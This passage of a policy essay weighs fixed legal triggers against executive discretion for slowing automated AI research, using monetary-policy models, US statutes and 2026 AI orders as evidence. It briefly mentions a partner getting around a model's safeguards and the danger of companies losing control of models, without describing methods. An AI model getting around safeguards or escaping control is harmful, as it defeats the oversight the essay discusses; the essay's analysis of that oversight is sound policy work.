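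Discretion can help in negotiations too. If American law slowed American companies automatically, China would benefit without giving anything up, whereas a president with discretion can offer to slow down if China does the same. But discretion can also weaken a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who cannot make a concession is in a strong position to refuse it. If a statute allowed a slowdown only in exchange for an equivalent Chinese one, Chinese negotiators would have no reason to hold out for a better offer. They would also want a deal that outlasts the president who signs it. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that President Obama had reached with Iran three years earlier, without needing Congress's approval.

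### Does law bind a president in an emergency?

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the more radical argument that law does little to constrain an American president, least of all in an emergency. In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Huq (2012) summarises their view that legislators and judges are always behind events and that in a crisis the executive "governs nearly alone". In their view, public opinion and the next election hold a president back instead. Lawfare finds the book's title misleading because politics still binds the president they describe.

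Part of their evidence is the record of laws meant to restrain the executive. According to Law & Liberty's review, they regard the War Powers Act of 1973, which limits how long a president can keep troops in combat without authorisation, as a dead letter. They think the general statute on agency procedure has lasted only because it is flexible enough to let the government do what it needs to.

A later case fits their view. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept renewing the instruction until a deal for the American business closed a year later. An automatic trigger on AI research could fail in the same way if the president had to enforce it and did not want to.

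Huq replies that during the financial crisis, on 25 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for legislation. He would have had no reason to do this if the executive could govern alone. Congress passed the rescue eight days later, so it can also move quickly when the executive asks. Huq adds that Congress stopped Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on moving detainees. He thinks law and politics work together, because politicians use legal powers to fight each other. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that vague legal standards have strengthened judges rather than presidents, because judges can choose how closely to examine an agency's decision.

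In Huq's examples, though, Congress blocks a president or withholds something he needs. An AI trigger would have to make a reluctant president act, which is harder. Huq's wider point still favours a statute. Once a certifier announces that an indicator has crossed a legal threshold, a president who does nothing is openly ignoring the law, and opponents can say so in court and at the next election, whereas under discretion they can only say that he has judged badly.

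### The powers an administration already has

An administration that did want to slow AI research without a new law would probably look first at three statutes:

| Statute | What it allows | How far it reaches AI research | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president can put defence orders ahead of other customers, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information from industry | It could require reports, or reserve computing power for government work | Most of its powers lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them |
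| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | It could cut off foreign investors, but not research with no foreign involvement | In force, although the Supreme Court has ruled that it does not authorise tariffs |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department can require licences to send technology abroad or to share it with foreign nationals in the United States | It could stop foreign staff from using a model | In force, with no expiry date |

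Congress wrote none of these laws to slow down American companies at home. The Defense Production Act is mainly meant to increase production. An administration might reserve so much computing power for safety testing that little was left for research, but a company would argue that this amounted to a pause. IEEPA is better suited to foreign transactions, and President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

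Export controls come closest to reaching internal research. To comply with the June order, Anthropic suspended access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a licence requirement on an unreleased model could slow a laboratory noticeably. But American staff and the AI systems working for them could carry on, so the measure would slow a company less if it had automated more of its research.

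The same statute also supports controls on advanced chips, which slow foreign developers. These controls could make restraint at home safer by reducing the risk that a rival catches up in the meantime, but they do not require domestic developers to hold back.

### Policy by order and by handshake

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports, including safety test results, from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

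Trump has since used orders to pursue policies that Congress refused to adopt, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years. That December he signed an order to limit state regulation and had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. But an order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade judges.

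Trump's order of 2 June 2026 moved towards more oversight. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme was voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department used compulsory export controls against Anthropic. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

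By the autumn the administration favoured self-regulation. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised four layers of oversight:

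- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. None of its four layers limits the pace of research or specifies what should happen if research accelerates. The text does accept that the measures could later become law, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports.

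On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order puts no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), though it gave his science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report should arrive around the beginning of February 2027.

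Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. In the same speech, he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" and said his government would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

Within four months in 2026, the same administration forced two models offline and then asked the industry to supervise itself. A defender of discretion could call this healthy adaptation, since the June controls addressed a specific concern and the department removed them after reviewing the models. But such changes make it hard for a company deciding whether to build a data centre to predict what the government will do years from now.

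### What a reputation is worth

A government can sometimes make a promise credible without a law, because breaking it would lose the government trust that it needs later. Barro and Gordon work this out for the inflation model described earlier. With a = 1 and b = 4, a central bank that promises zero inflation and then breaks its promise gains 8 this year. People respond by expecting 4% inflation next year, so the bank suffers a harm of 8 that it would have avoided by keeping its promise. After that year, people trust the bank again.

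The bank keeps its promise if the future loss matters at least as much to it as the present gain. Let *q* be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If *q* is less than 1, the loss counts for only 8q, so nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation. A less ambitious promise can work. If the bank promises inflation of π, it gains (4 − π)²/2 by breaking the promise and loses q(16 − π²)/2. These are equal when

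π = 4(1 − q)/(1 + q)

The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise rises from about 0.2% when *q* is 0.9 to 1.3% when *q* is 0.5, because a bank that cares less about next year has less to fear from losing trust.

In the invented AI example, a government that has promised restraint may find that developers have built heavily anyway. Restraint would then cause a loss of 130 and prevent harm of 100, so breaking the promise reduces the total loss by 30. If a similar episode will follow, society will lose 60 in it if developers trust the government and 100 if they do not. Breaking the promise therefore gives up trust worth 40 in the next episode, and a government that gives that episode a weight above 0.75 will keep its promise. Developers who understand this hold back in the first place, so the government never faces the loss of 130.

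The government has less reason to keep its word if the danger may come only once. If there is an even chance of a second episode, trust is worth at most 20, and the government breaks its word to save 30. If there will be no second episode, trust is worth nothing. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, and reputation would be useless in that case. Developers can do the same calculation, so they would disbelieve the promise from the start.

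Short terms in office have a similar effect. Barro and Gordon note that reputation fails completely if everyone knows when the last round will be. In the last round, a president has no future reputation to protect, so nobody believes a promise about it. That leaves no trust to lose in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A president's second term has a known last day. The result is less bleak than the theory suggests, because parties and agencies last longer and a president may care about their standing, or about being believed on other subjects such as trade and defence.

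But a new president does not have to honour a predecessor's promises, and may have made opposite ones. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Trump was keeping a promise when he ended Biden's policy. His statements since then have given him a reputation for letting AI development continue, which he has reason to protect.

Reputation also works badly when a policy depends on secret information. Stokey notes that it breaks down less often when people can easily monitor the policy. If a president promises to pause when intelligence reports justify it, and then doesn't pause, outsiders cannot tell whether he broke his promise or the reports were reassuring. Even the June controls, which were public, ended without either side explaining what technical changes had satisfied the government. A president who acts on secret information therefore has to give up some credibility.

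A government could improve its chances by first making and keeping smaller promises, such as inspecting a laboratory within a month of a certain reading. In a more complicated version of Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank builds up credibility when this is easy and draws on it in emergencies. The method has limits for AI, because a government that keeps a small promise has not shown that it would keep one that costs 130.

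### Favouring one company

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except a favourite. Their warning applies most strongly to discretion, because the executive then chooses whom to restrict as well as when. The June order named two models, both from Anthropic. Three months earlier, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway reports that a federal judge paused the designation with a preliminary injunction, but that an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for a stay in a separate case.

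This looks like hostility to Anthropic, but the evidence is inconclusive. The government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It also restrained OpenAI, though with a request rather than the order it gave Anthropic. Without published criteria, neither the companies nor the public could check whether the two cases deserved different treatment.

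Before lifting the controls, the government also decided who could use the models, letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. If a model gives its users a large advantage, choosing the customers could distort competition as much as choosing the developer.

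A fixed rule makes favouritism harder, since every company that crosses the threshold faces the same response. Legislators also have to choose the threshold in public, perhaps before they know which company will cross it first. But the industry has so few leaders that they can often guess, and a legislature can single out a company just as a president can. The TikTok law, for example, named the company it targeted. Officials can also bend a rule when they apply it, as a regulator did when he let IndyMac backdate a capital contribution.

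Even a rule written in good faith can favor some companies over others. A pause on new training runs helps a company that has just finished one. A threshold based on the share of research led by AI would apply to a company that counts carefully before one that counts loosely. Fist and colleagues want policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and this kind of rule could unintentionally fail that test. A president with discretion could correct the unfairness by treating the careful company more leniently, but could also use fairness as a pretext for rewarding a friend.

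## Not knowing the right remedy as an argument for discretion

A government could face no political pressure, have good evidence that AI research is speeding up, and still not know what to do about it. This is the basis of an argument for leaving the response to whoever is in office at the time:

1. Nobody knows which measure would make an acceleration safer.
2. A measure that a legislature fixes today could prove useless or harmful.
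3. Better information will arrive before the government has to act.
4. The government should therefore choose the measure later.

The earlier comparison of surprise with political pressure assumed that responses differ only in degree. The doubt here is more basic, because a given measure might not work at all.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a version of this argument in which the government prepares hard while it waits. Bullock (2026) describes the idea as a guiding philosophy for his work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody yet knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology this important to the military will need some government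 oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend an "almost unlimited" amount preparing to regulate well later. The money would pay for collecting confidential reports from AI companies, testing models, securing laboratories against theft and hiring experts. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers. They would accept a 95% chance that any one of these measures achieved nothing, because even a slightly better outcome would be worth far more than the cost.

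As evidence that early rules go wrong, they cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping shortly before personal computers made it mostly obsolete. One bad law does not show how often early regulation fails. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give an example closer to an emergency. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

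### Three measures against three dangers

A government might cap the computing power a company can use for research, require the company to admit outside evaluators, or stop it from using its newest models in its own work (*internal deployment*). How much each measure would help depends on what goes wrong. Fist and colleagues describe three dangers. AI could give attackers new capabilities faster than defenders can respond, companies could lose control of their models, or one company could become too powerful by keeping much better models to itself.

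Halting internal deployment interrupts the feedback loop most directly. It would help against loss of control and narrow the gap between a company's private models and everyone else's. But it would do little about attackers who use public models, and might help them if a company that could not use a model internally released it sooner. It could also take the best models away from the staff who work on safety.

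A cap on research computing would work well if progress depends on large experiments, but nobody knows whether it does. If it does not, companies would run smaller experiments and look for more efficient methods, and those methods would weaken any later limit on computing power. The cap would also be hard to police. Fist and colleagues suggest measuring a data centre's power use, because training a model tends to draw more power, in coordinated peaks, than running one does. But an AI system doing research is a model being run, so its power use might look the same as that of a model answering customers' questions.

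Outside evaluators would help against all three dangers, though they would not slow anything by themselves. They could leak trade secrets or falsely reassure the public, but they are unlikely to make an acceleration much worse. Not knowing the right remedy is therefore only a weak reason not to require evaluators, though it is a strong reason not to commit to a cap or a halt today.

A government won't get better information just by waiting, because US law requires companies to disclose very little about their automated research. Evaluators are one way it could get that information, so it makes little sense to wait for it before appointing them.

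Giving a few research teams less computing power and measuring how much they slow down could resolve some of the uncertainty about a cap now. A long halt is harder to study. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait may show how much a brief delay sets back one company, but not how a whole industry would react to a delay of several months. A government that only watches an acceleration will learn more about the danger than about the remedies.

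### A smaller dose of an uncertain remedy

Economists have a formal version of the advice to be careful with an untested remedy. It comes from Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, and Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, sets it out in a simple form. Let *x* be the size of the danger and *r* the strength of the response. Each unit of response removes *k* units of danger on average, but the true figure is uncertain, with variance *v*. If society's loss is the square of whatever danger remains, or of the excess restraint if the response goes too far, the expected loss is

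(x − kr)² + vr²

The first term falls as the response approaches x/k, the strength that would remove the danger on average. The second rises with *r*, because a larger dose makes the result less predictable. The best response is

r = kx/(k² + v)

which is smaller than x/k whenever the effect is uncertain. Suppose the danger is 10 and each unit of response removes either 0.5 or 1.5 units of it, with equal probability. Then *k* is 1 and *v* is 0.25, so the best response is 8, where a government sure of the effect would choose 10. Barlevy points out that only uncertainty about the instrument matters here. Independent uncertainty about other influences on the outcome leaves the best dose unchanged.

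This gives a government a reason to act less strongly, but no reason to wait. The formula still gives a dose of 8 now rather than zero, and a legislature could write that smaller dose into an automatic trigger.

The advice can also be wrong when harm is irreversible. In the same example, suppose a disaster follows if more than 4 units of danger remain. When the measure works badly, which is half the time, a response of 8 leaves 6 units and a response of 10 leaves 5, so neither prevents the disaster. A response of 12 prevents it in both cases, though it restrains research far too much if the measure works well. The squared loss doesn't capture this because it counts a disaster as only a somewhat larger error.

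Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can also call for a stronger response. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, tests this with a thousand random versions of a simple economy. The best response to a shock was weaker than under certainty when the effect of policy was uncertain, but stronger when the persistence of the shock was uncertain. If a shock fades quickly, the effects of an overreaction fade with it, whereas a weak response to a lasting shock keeps doing harm. When both are uncertain, the best response can be either weaker or stronger than under certainty.

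Nobody knows whether AI self-acceleration would sustain itself or fade, so the case for a stronger response may apply. But that case assumes that excessive restraint soon corrects itself. Winter and Bullock think regulation tends to last longer than people expect, and if they are right, too strong a response could also do lasting harm.

Brainard's formula requires a value for *v*, and nobody has one for any of the three AI measures. Barlevy reviews an alternative called *minimax*, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, minimax would rule out any measure that might increase the danger, however likely it was to help, because doing nothing has a better worst case. It might therefore rule out a halt to internal deployment. However, the result depends on which scenarios the government includes. If the government believes that doing nothing could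 end in a catastrophe that no measure could make worse, doing nothing no longer has the better worst case.

### Settling who decides

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when a law gets its content. A speed limit is a *rule* because its content is set before anyone drives. A duty to drive safely is a *standard* because a court decides what it requires afterwards, when judging what a driver did. Rules generally cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

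A rule is therefore most worthwhile when it will apply often and to many people. A response to AI self-acceleration might apply only once, to a handful of companies, so a legislature could spend years designing a measure that nobody ever needs. But Kaplow finds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can cheaply learn its requirements before they act. A standard whose content is decided only during the acceleration comes too late to guide developers who are planning data centres today.

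Kaplow also separates a law's timing from its complexity. A rule can be detailed, and a standard can be simple. If one cap would be too crude for companies that do very different kinds of research, the legislature could write a more detailed cap now. It would need to wait only if it could not yet know the details.

The economic theory of *incomplete contracts* deals with agreements whose parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, such as a twenty-year supply deal between two companies. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that what matters is who has the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. That right affects behaviour long before anyone uses it, since a supplier who expects the customer to dictate terms later will invest less now.

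A statute can leave the remedy open but name the person who will choose it. Developers will build more freely if that person is close to the industry than if she is a cautious regulator. Not knowing the right remedy is not by itself a reason to leave the choice to the president, since an agency or a legislative committee could also wait for better evidence.

Loan contracts often let the borrower run the business as long as it meets the terms, but give the lender new rights, such as taking over assets, if the borrower defaults. The contract specifies when the lender gains those rights but not how it must use them. An AI law could similarly give an agency control over some research decisions once a certifier had declared a threshold crossed.

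Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. In a pilot study, they rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list against various AI crises. They judged that a government could rarely use these capabilities in time unless it had prepared them. The ratings are only suggestive, because they came from the researchers' own team, with at most two for each capability.

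### Low-regret measures and conditional pacing

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, look for measures that a government would not regret even if the danger never came. They set five criteria. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or have clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely
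- avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Outside evaluators could meet all five. A cap imposed today would fail the third, because companies would pay for it even if there were no danger. A cap that applied only after a threshold was crossed would cost much less in that case, though the prospect of it might still discourage some investment.

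This is the attraction of the institute's conditional version of *pacing*, or deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research. AI progress could still be much faster than today, because the policy is meant to avoid only the most dangerous jumps in capability. Like Bengio and colleagues, Fist and colleagues think naming a threshold could help people who disagree about the future to compromise.

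But their recommendation commits the government to very little. They want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines under which crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving staff and computing power away from automated research. They do not ask anyone to promise to follow the guidelines, and they think the main benefit is having planned for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities. Such a plan is unlikely to lock in the wrong remedy, but it gives developers little reason to expect restraint.

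They also recommend research that would make more remedies possible. Methods for verifying how another country uses its AI chips are immature, and even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues warn that without better tools, pacing may in practice mean a complete pause. Better verification would therefore help a government that has not yet decided what to limit.

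The low-regret approach may favour measures that are easy to agree on over those that would stop a crisis. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only measures that would decisively stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%, the most of any measure. A government that prepared only the measures everyone could support might therefore lack the one it needed most.

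### Buying time to choose

A legislature that does not know the right remedy can still commit to a *holding measure*, a temporary restriction that limits harm while the government investigates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of two measures would prevent harm worth 100 and the other would do nothing. Each costs 20, and nobody knows which one works. Picking one at random gains 30 on average, while using both gains 60.

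Waiting until the evidence identifies the right measure gains 80, minus any harm that happens during the wait. Waiting is therefore better than using both measures only if less than a fifth of the total harm happens in that time. A holding measure that cost 10 and stopped the harm during the investigation would gain 70. If the wrong measure itself did harm worth 50, using both would gain only 10, and the holding measure would be better by a wider margin.

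For AI, a holding measure might last 30 days. Companies could keep using existing models for research but not introduce new ones, and would have to preserve records and admit evaluators. The measure's effect would also be uncertain, since the existing models might be good enough to keep the acceleration going. A government that still had no remedy after 30 days would be tempted to extend the measure, so the law would need a firm limit on renewals.

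The Montreal Protocol shows that a firm commitment can leave room for learning. Winter and Bullock themselves cite it as an intervention that worked. Governments signed it in 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty froze consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons at 1986 levels, then required cuts that would reach 50% by the end of the 1990s. It also required expert reviews at least every four years and let a large majority of members tighten the cuts for everyone. In 1990 the members agreed to phase the chemicals out.

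However, those governments had good reason to think that fewer of these chemicals would mean less damage, and mainly had to learn how far to cut them. A government restricting AI research may not know whether a measure will reduce the danger, and it could not wait four years for a review.

A legislature that does not know the right remedy could also commit to a procedure, for example by giving an agency 30 days after a threshold is crossed to choose a measure and publish its reasons. But the agency could decide to do nothing and still meet the deadline by publishing its reasons.

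### How long uncertainty can excuse delay

Some doubt about the remedy will always remain, so an official who would rather not act can ask for another study. Companies can prolong the doubt too, because they hold most of the evidence. Fist and colleagues recall that tobacco companies knew more about the effects of smoking than the public did, and used their money and influence to deceive people. Requiring officials to state beforehand what evidence would justify each measure would make it harder, though not impossible, to use doubt as an excuse for not acting.

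Waiting also removes options, as Barnett's list of closing pathways suggests. Winter and Bullock accept that if a government starts preparing only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late. But better staff and information do not stop developers from building on the assumption that research will continue, so restraint could still be too expensive by the time the government knew what to do.

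Their strategy also leaves unclear who would have the legal power to act. They support flexible powers for agencies and regard if-then rules as one useful tool. But they deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could abuse them, and they cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. If existing powers proved too weak, the government would have to ask Congress for a new law during the acceleration. Winter and Bullock note elsewhere in the essay that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

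The argument from ignorance therefore works against some kinds of commitment much better than others:

| Commitment | Does ignorance of the remedy count against it? |
|---|---|
| A large cap or long halt that nobody can replace | Strongly, because it may be the wrong measure |
| A modest cap or halt that an agency can replace with an equally strong measure | Somewhat, because the first measure could still do harm |
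| A short holding measure | Little, if it is cheap and has a firm end date |
| A deadline for choosing a remedy | Hardly at all, but the choice may be to do nothing |
| Reporting, outside evaluators and a working shutdown mechanism | Hardly at all, because they help with many remedies |

A president who has to choose between a cap and a halt during an acceleration will know more than a legislature does today only if someone has collected the evidence. A duty on companies to report that evidence would have to start well before then, so leaving everything to the executive is not the natural alternative to the commitments that fail.

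## What monetary policy shows about rules and independent agencies

A legislature that trusts neither a fixed law nor a president's discretion can delegate the decision to a body that neither the legislature nor the president runs from day to day. Central banks are the best-known example. Governments made them independent to resist the temptation to create surprise inflation. The three other remedies governments have tried are a formula, a numerical target and a currency tied to a foreign one.

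### Formulas that central banks read but do not obey

Milton Friedman wanted to remove all judgement from monetary policy. In 1960 he proposed that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) expand the money supply by the same percentage every year, between 3% and 5%, whatever the economy was doing. Prices would stay roughly stable as long as each dollar changed hands about as often as before.

The Fed began to take money targets seriously in October 1979 and gave them up about three years later. American banks had started paying interest on ordinary checking accounts, so people kept savings in them and each dollar changed hands less often. In 1986 the narrow money supply grew more than 15%, but consumer prices rose only about 1%. Holding money growth to 4% that year would have squeezed the economy needlessly. Better software is making compute thresholds for AI less useful in much the same way.

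Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, offered a formula that responds to events:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here *r* is the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Fed steers, *p* is inflation over the past year, and *y* is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that suits an economy in balance. If inflation is 4% and the output gap is 1%, the formula gives 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2, or 7.5%. Each extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by one and a half points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

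The formula closely matched what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, although the Fed was not following it. The main exception came after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Fed cut rates. Taylor thought officials needed more than a simple rule in such cases. He also pointed out that a quarter is too short to smooth out temporary price changes, but too long to hold interest rates fixed when a recession begins. He still did not recommend pure discretion, in which officials start from scratch each time. In his view, officials who apply a settled plan with judgement are following a rule.

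The formula's constants are also open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Current Stance of Monetary Policy Using a Taylor Rule* labels both of the 2s as assumptions. In September 2026 one of the Fed's preferred measures of inflation stood at 3.3%, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*. With output on trend, Taylor's formula gives about 6%. Many economists now think the last constant should be nearer 1, which gives about 5%. If output were also 2% below trend, the formula would give about 4%, close to the 3.9% that the Fed had set. So people who agree on the inflation figure can still disagree by two percentage points about what the formula requires.

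Some members of Congress wanted to give the formula legal force. A bill that passed the House in November 2015 would have made the Fed choose a rule, compare it with Taylor's and justify any departure. Taylor and many other economists signed a statement in favour of such legislation in 2016, as *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* recounts, but the Senate never passed the bill. The Fed now usually publishes the results of several formulas in its reports to Congress, but it does not have to follow them.

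There is some evidence that staying close to a formula helps. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, compared actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates several formulas would have given, using only data officials had at the time. Economies were more stable, mainly in inflation, when policy was closer to the formulas. But the causation may partly run the other way, because a calm economy gives a central bank fewer reasons to depart from a formula.

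### A banker with different priorities

The conservative central banker in Lohmann's model comes from Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed in 1985 that a government should appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Because such a banker responds too weakly to shocks, Rogoff concluded that the appointee should be more conservative than society but should not care only about inflation.

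A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose society's loss is

π² + (y − 2)²

where π is inflation and *y* is output relative to its sustainable level. The 2 means that society would like output two points higher than the economy can sustain. A point of surprise inflation raises output by a point. After people have formed their expectations, a shock with a standard deviation of 2 hits output, and the banker sees it before acting.

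| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A banker who shares society's preferences | 2% | 6.0 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 4.0 |
| A banker who gives output about 0.3 of the weight society does | 0.6% | 2.9 |
| A banker who shares society's preferences but pays a penalty of 4 for each point of inflation | 0% | 2.0 |

(The losses leave out 4 that no arrangement can avoid, because output cannot stay above its sustainable level on average.)

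The last row shows the solution Carl Walsh published in 1995. A penalty proportional to inflation exactly offsets the temptation and leaves the banker's response to shocks unchanged, so the government does not have to find someone with unusual preferences. Bennett McCallum objected in the same year that someone has to collect the penalty. If the government collects it, the party that wanted the inflation can excuse the banker whenever that is convenient.

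New Zealand came closest to Walsh's contract. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the central bank governor signed a public agreement on an inflation target, at first 0% to 2%. The minister could dismiss the governor for missing the target. Inflation went slightly above 2% in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

For an AI agency, Rogoff's remedy means appointing a head who worries more about acceleration than the legislature does. A central banker's views on inflation are usually clear from years of speeches and votes. But most people who understand automated AI research work for AI companies, and few have ever had to decide whether to stop anything.

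### A fixed goal with free means

Under inflation targeting, the government or a law sets the goal, and the central bank independently chooses how to reach it. New Zealand began this in 1990, and Canada and the United Kingdom soon followed. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates itself, while the chancellor of the exchequer sets the target, now 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor must write the chancellor an open letter explaining why and what the bank will do.

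Having to write a letter is a mild penalty. British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, and the governor wrote several letters but kept his post. Still, the Bank of England raised its rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and inflation was back at 2% by May 2024, though much of the fall was due to lower energy prices.

It is hard to show that inflation targets themselves lower inflation. In 2003 Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there. After allowing for the starting point, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from the targets.

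New Zealand's law also had an emergency provision that an AI statute could copy. The government could order the central bank to pursue a different goal for at most a year, but it had to publish the order, so a minister who wanted more inflation had to ask for it publicly.

### Argentina ties the peso to the dollar

In April 1991 an Argentine law fixed the peso at one US dollar. It required the central bank to exchange pesos for dollars at that rate and to back the pesos it issued with reserves, which could include some dollar-denominated government bonds. This arrangement, close to a *currency board*, left almost no room for an independent monetary policy. Annual consumer price inflation fell from more than 1,000% in 1990 to about 4% in 1994.

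Because people believed the promise, households and companies borrowed in dollars while earning pesos, so a devaluation would have ruined many of them. This kept the peg in place even after it had begun to hurt. The dollar rose in the late 1990s, and Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its own currency fall in January 1999, but Argentina could not follow. By October 2001 unemployment was about 18%, and on 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to stop a run on the banks. Riots followed, President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, and his successor stopped paying much of the public debt.

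Argentina's Congress ended the peso's peg to the dollar on 6 January 2002 with an emergency law. The peso lost about 70% of its value within six months, and output fell by about 11% that year. The peg was set by an ordinary statute, but it had lasted because repeal would do so much damage. When the economy could no longer bear the peg, it suffered that damage on top of the strain of the peg itself.

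Some pegs last. With large reserves and wages that could fall, Hong Kong has kept its currency close to 7.8 to the US dollar since 1983, even through several years of falling prices after 1998. But Argentina shows that a commitment without a usable exit can be completely credible for years and still fail, and that those years of credibility can make the failure worse. An AI trigger would probably not create debts of this kind, but it could have a similarly lasting effect if companies moved their research abroad to avoid a pause, since repealing the law would not bring all of them back.

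### Does independence lower inflation?

In the best-known early study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared the legal independence of central banks in sixteen rich countries with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so countries with independent banks seemed to get lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

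Data from sixteen countries cannot establish whether central bank independence causes low inflation. German voters remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that let prices rise, with or without an independent bank. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence needs political support, above all from a financial sector that opposes inflation, and that the same support keeps inflation low. On this view, the law granting independence mostly reflects what voters and the financial sector already wanted.

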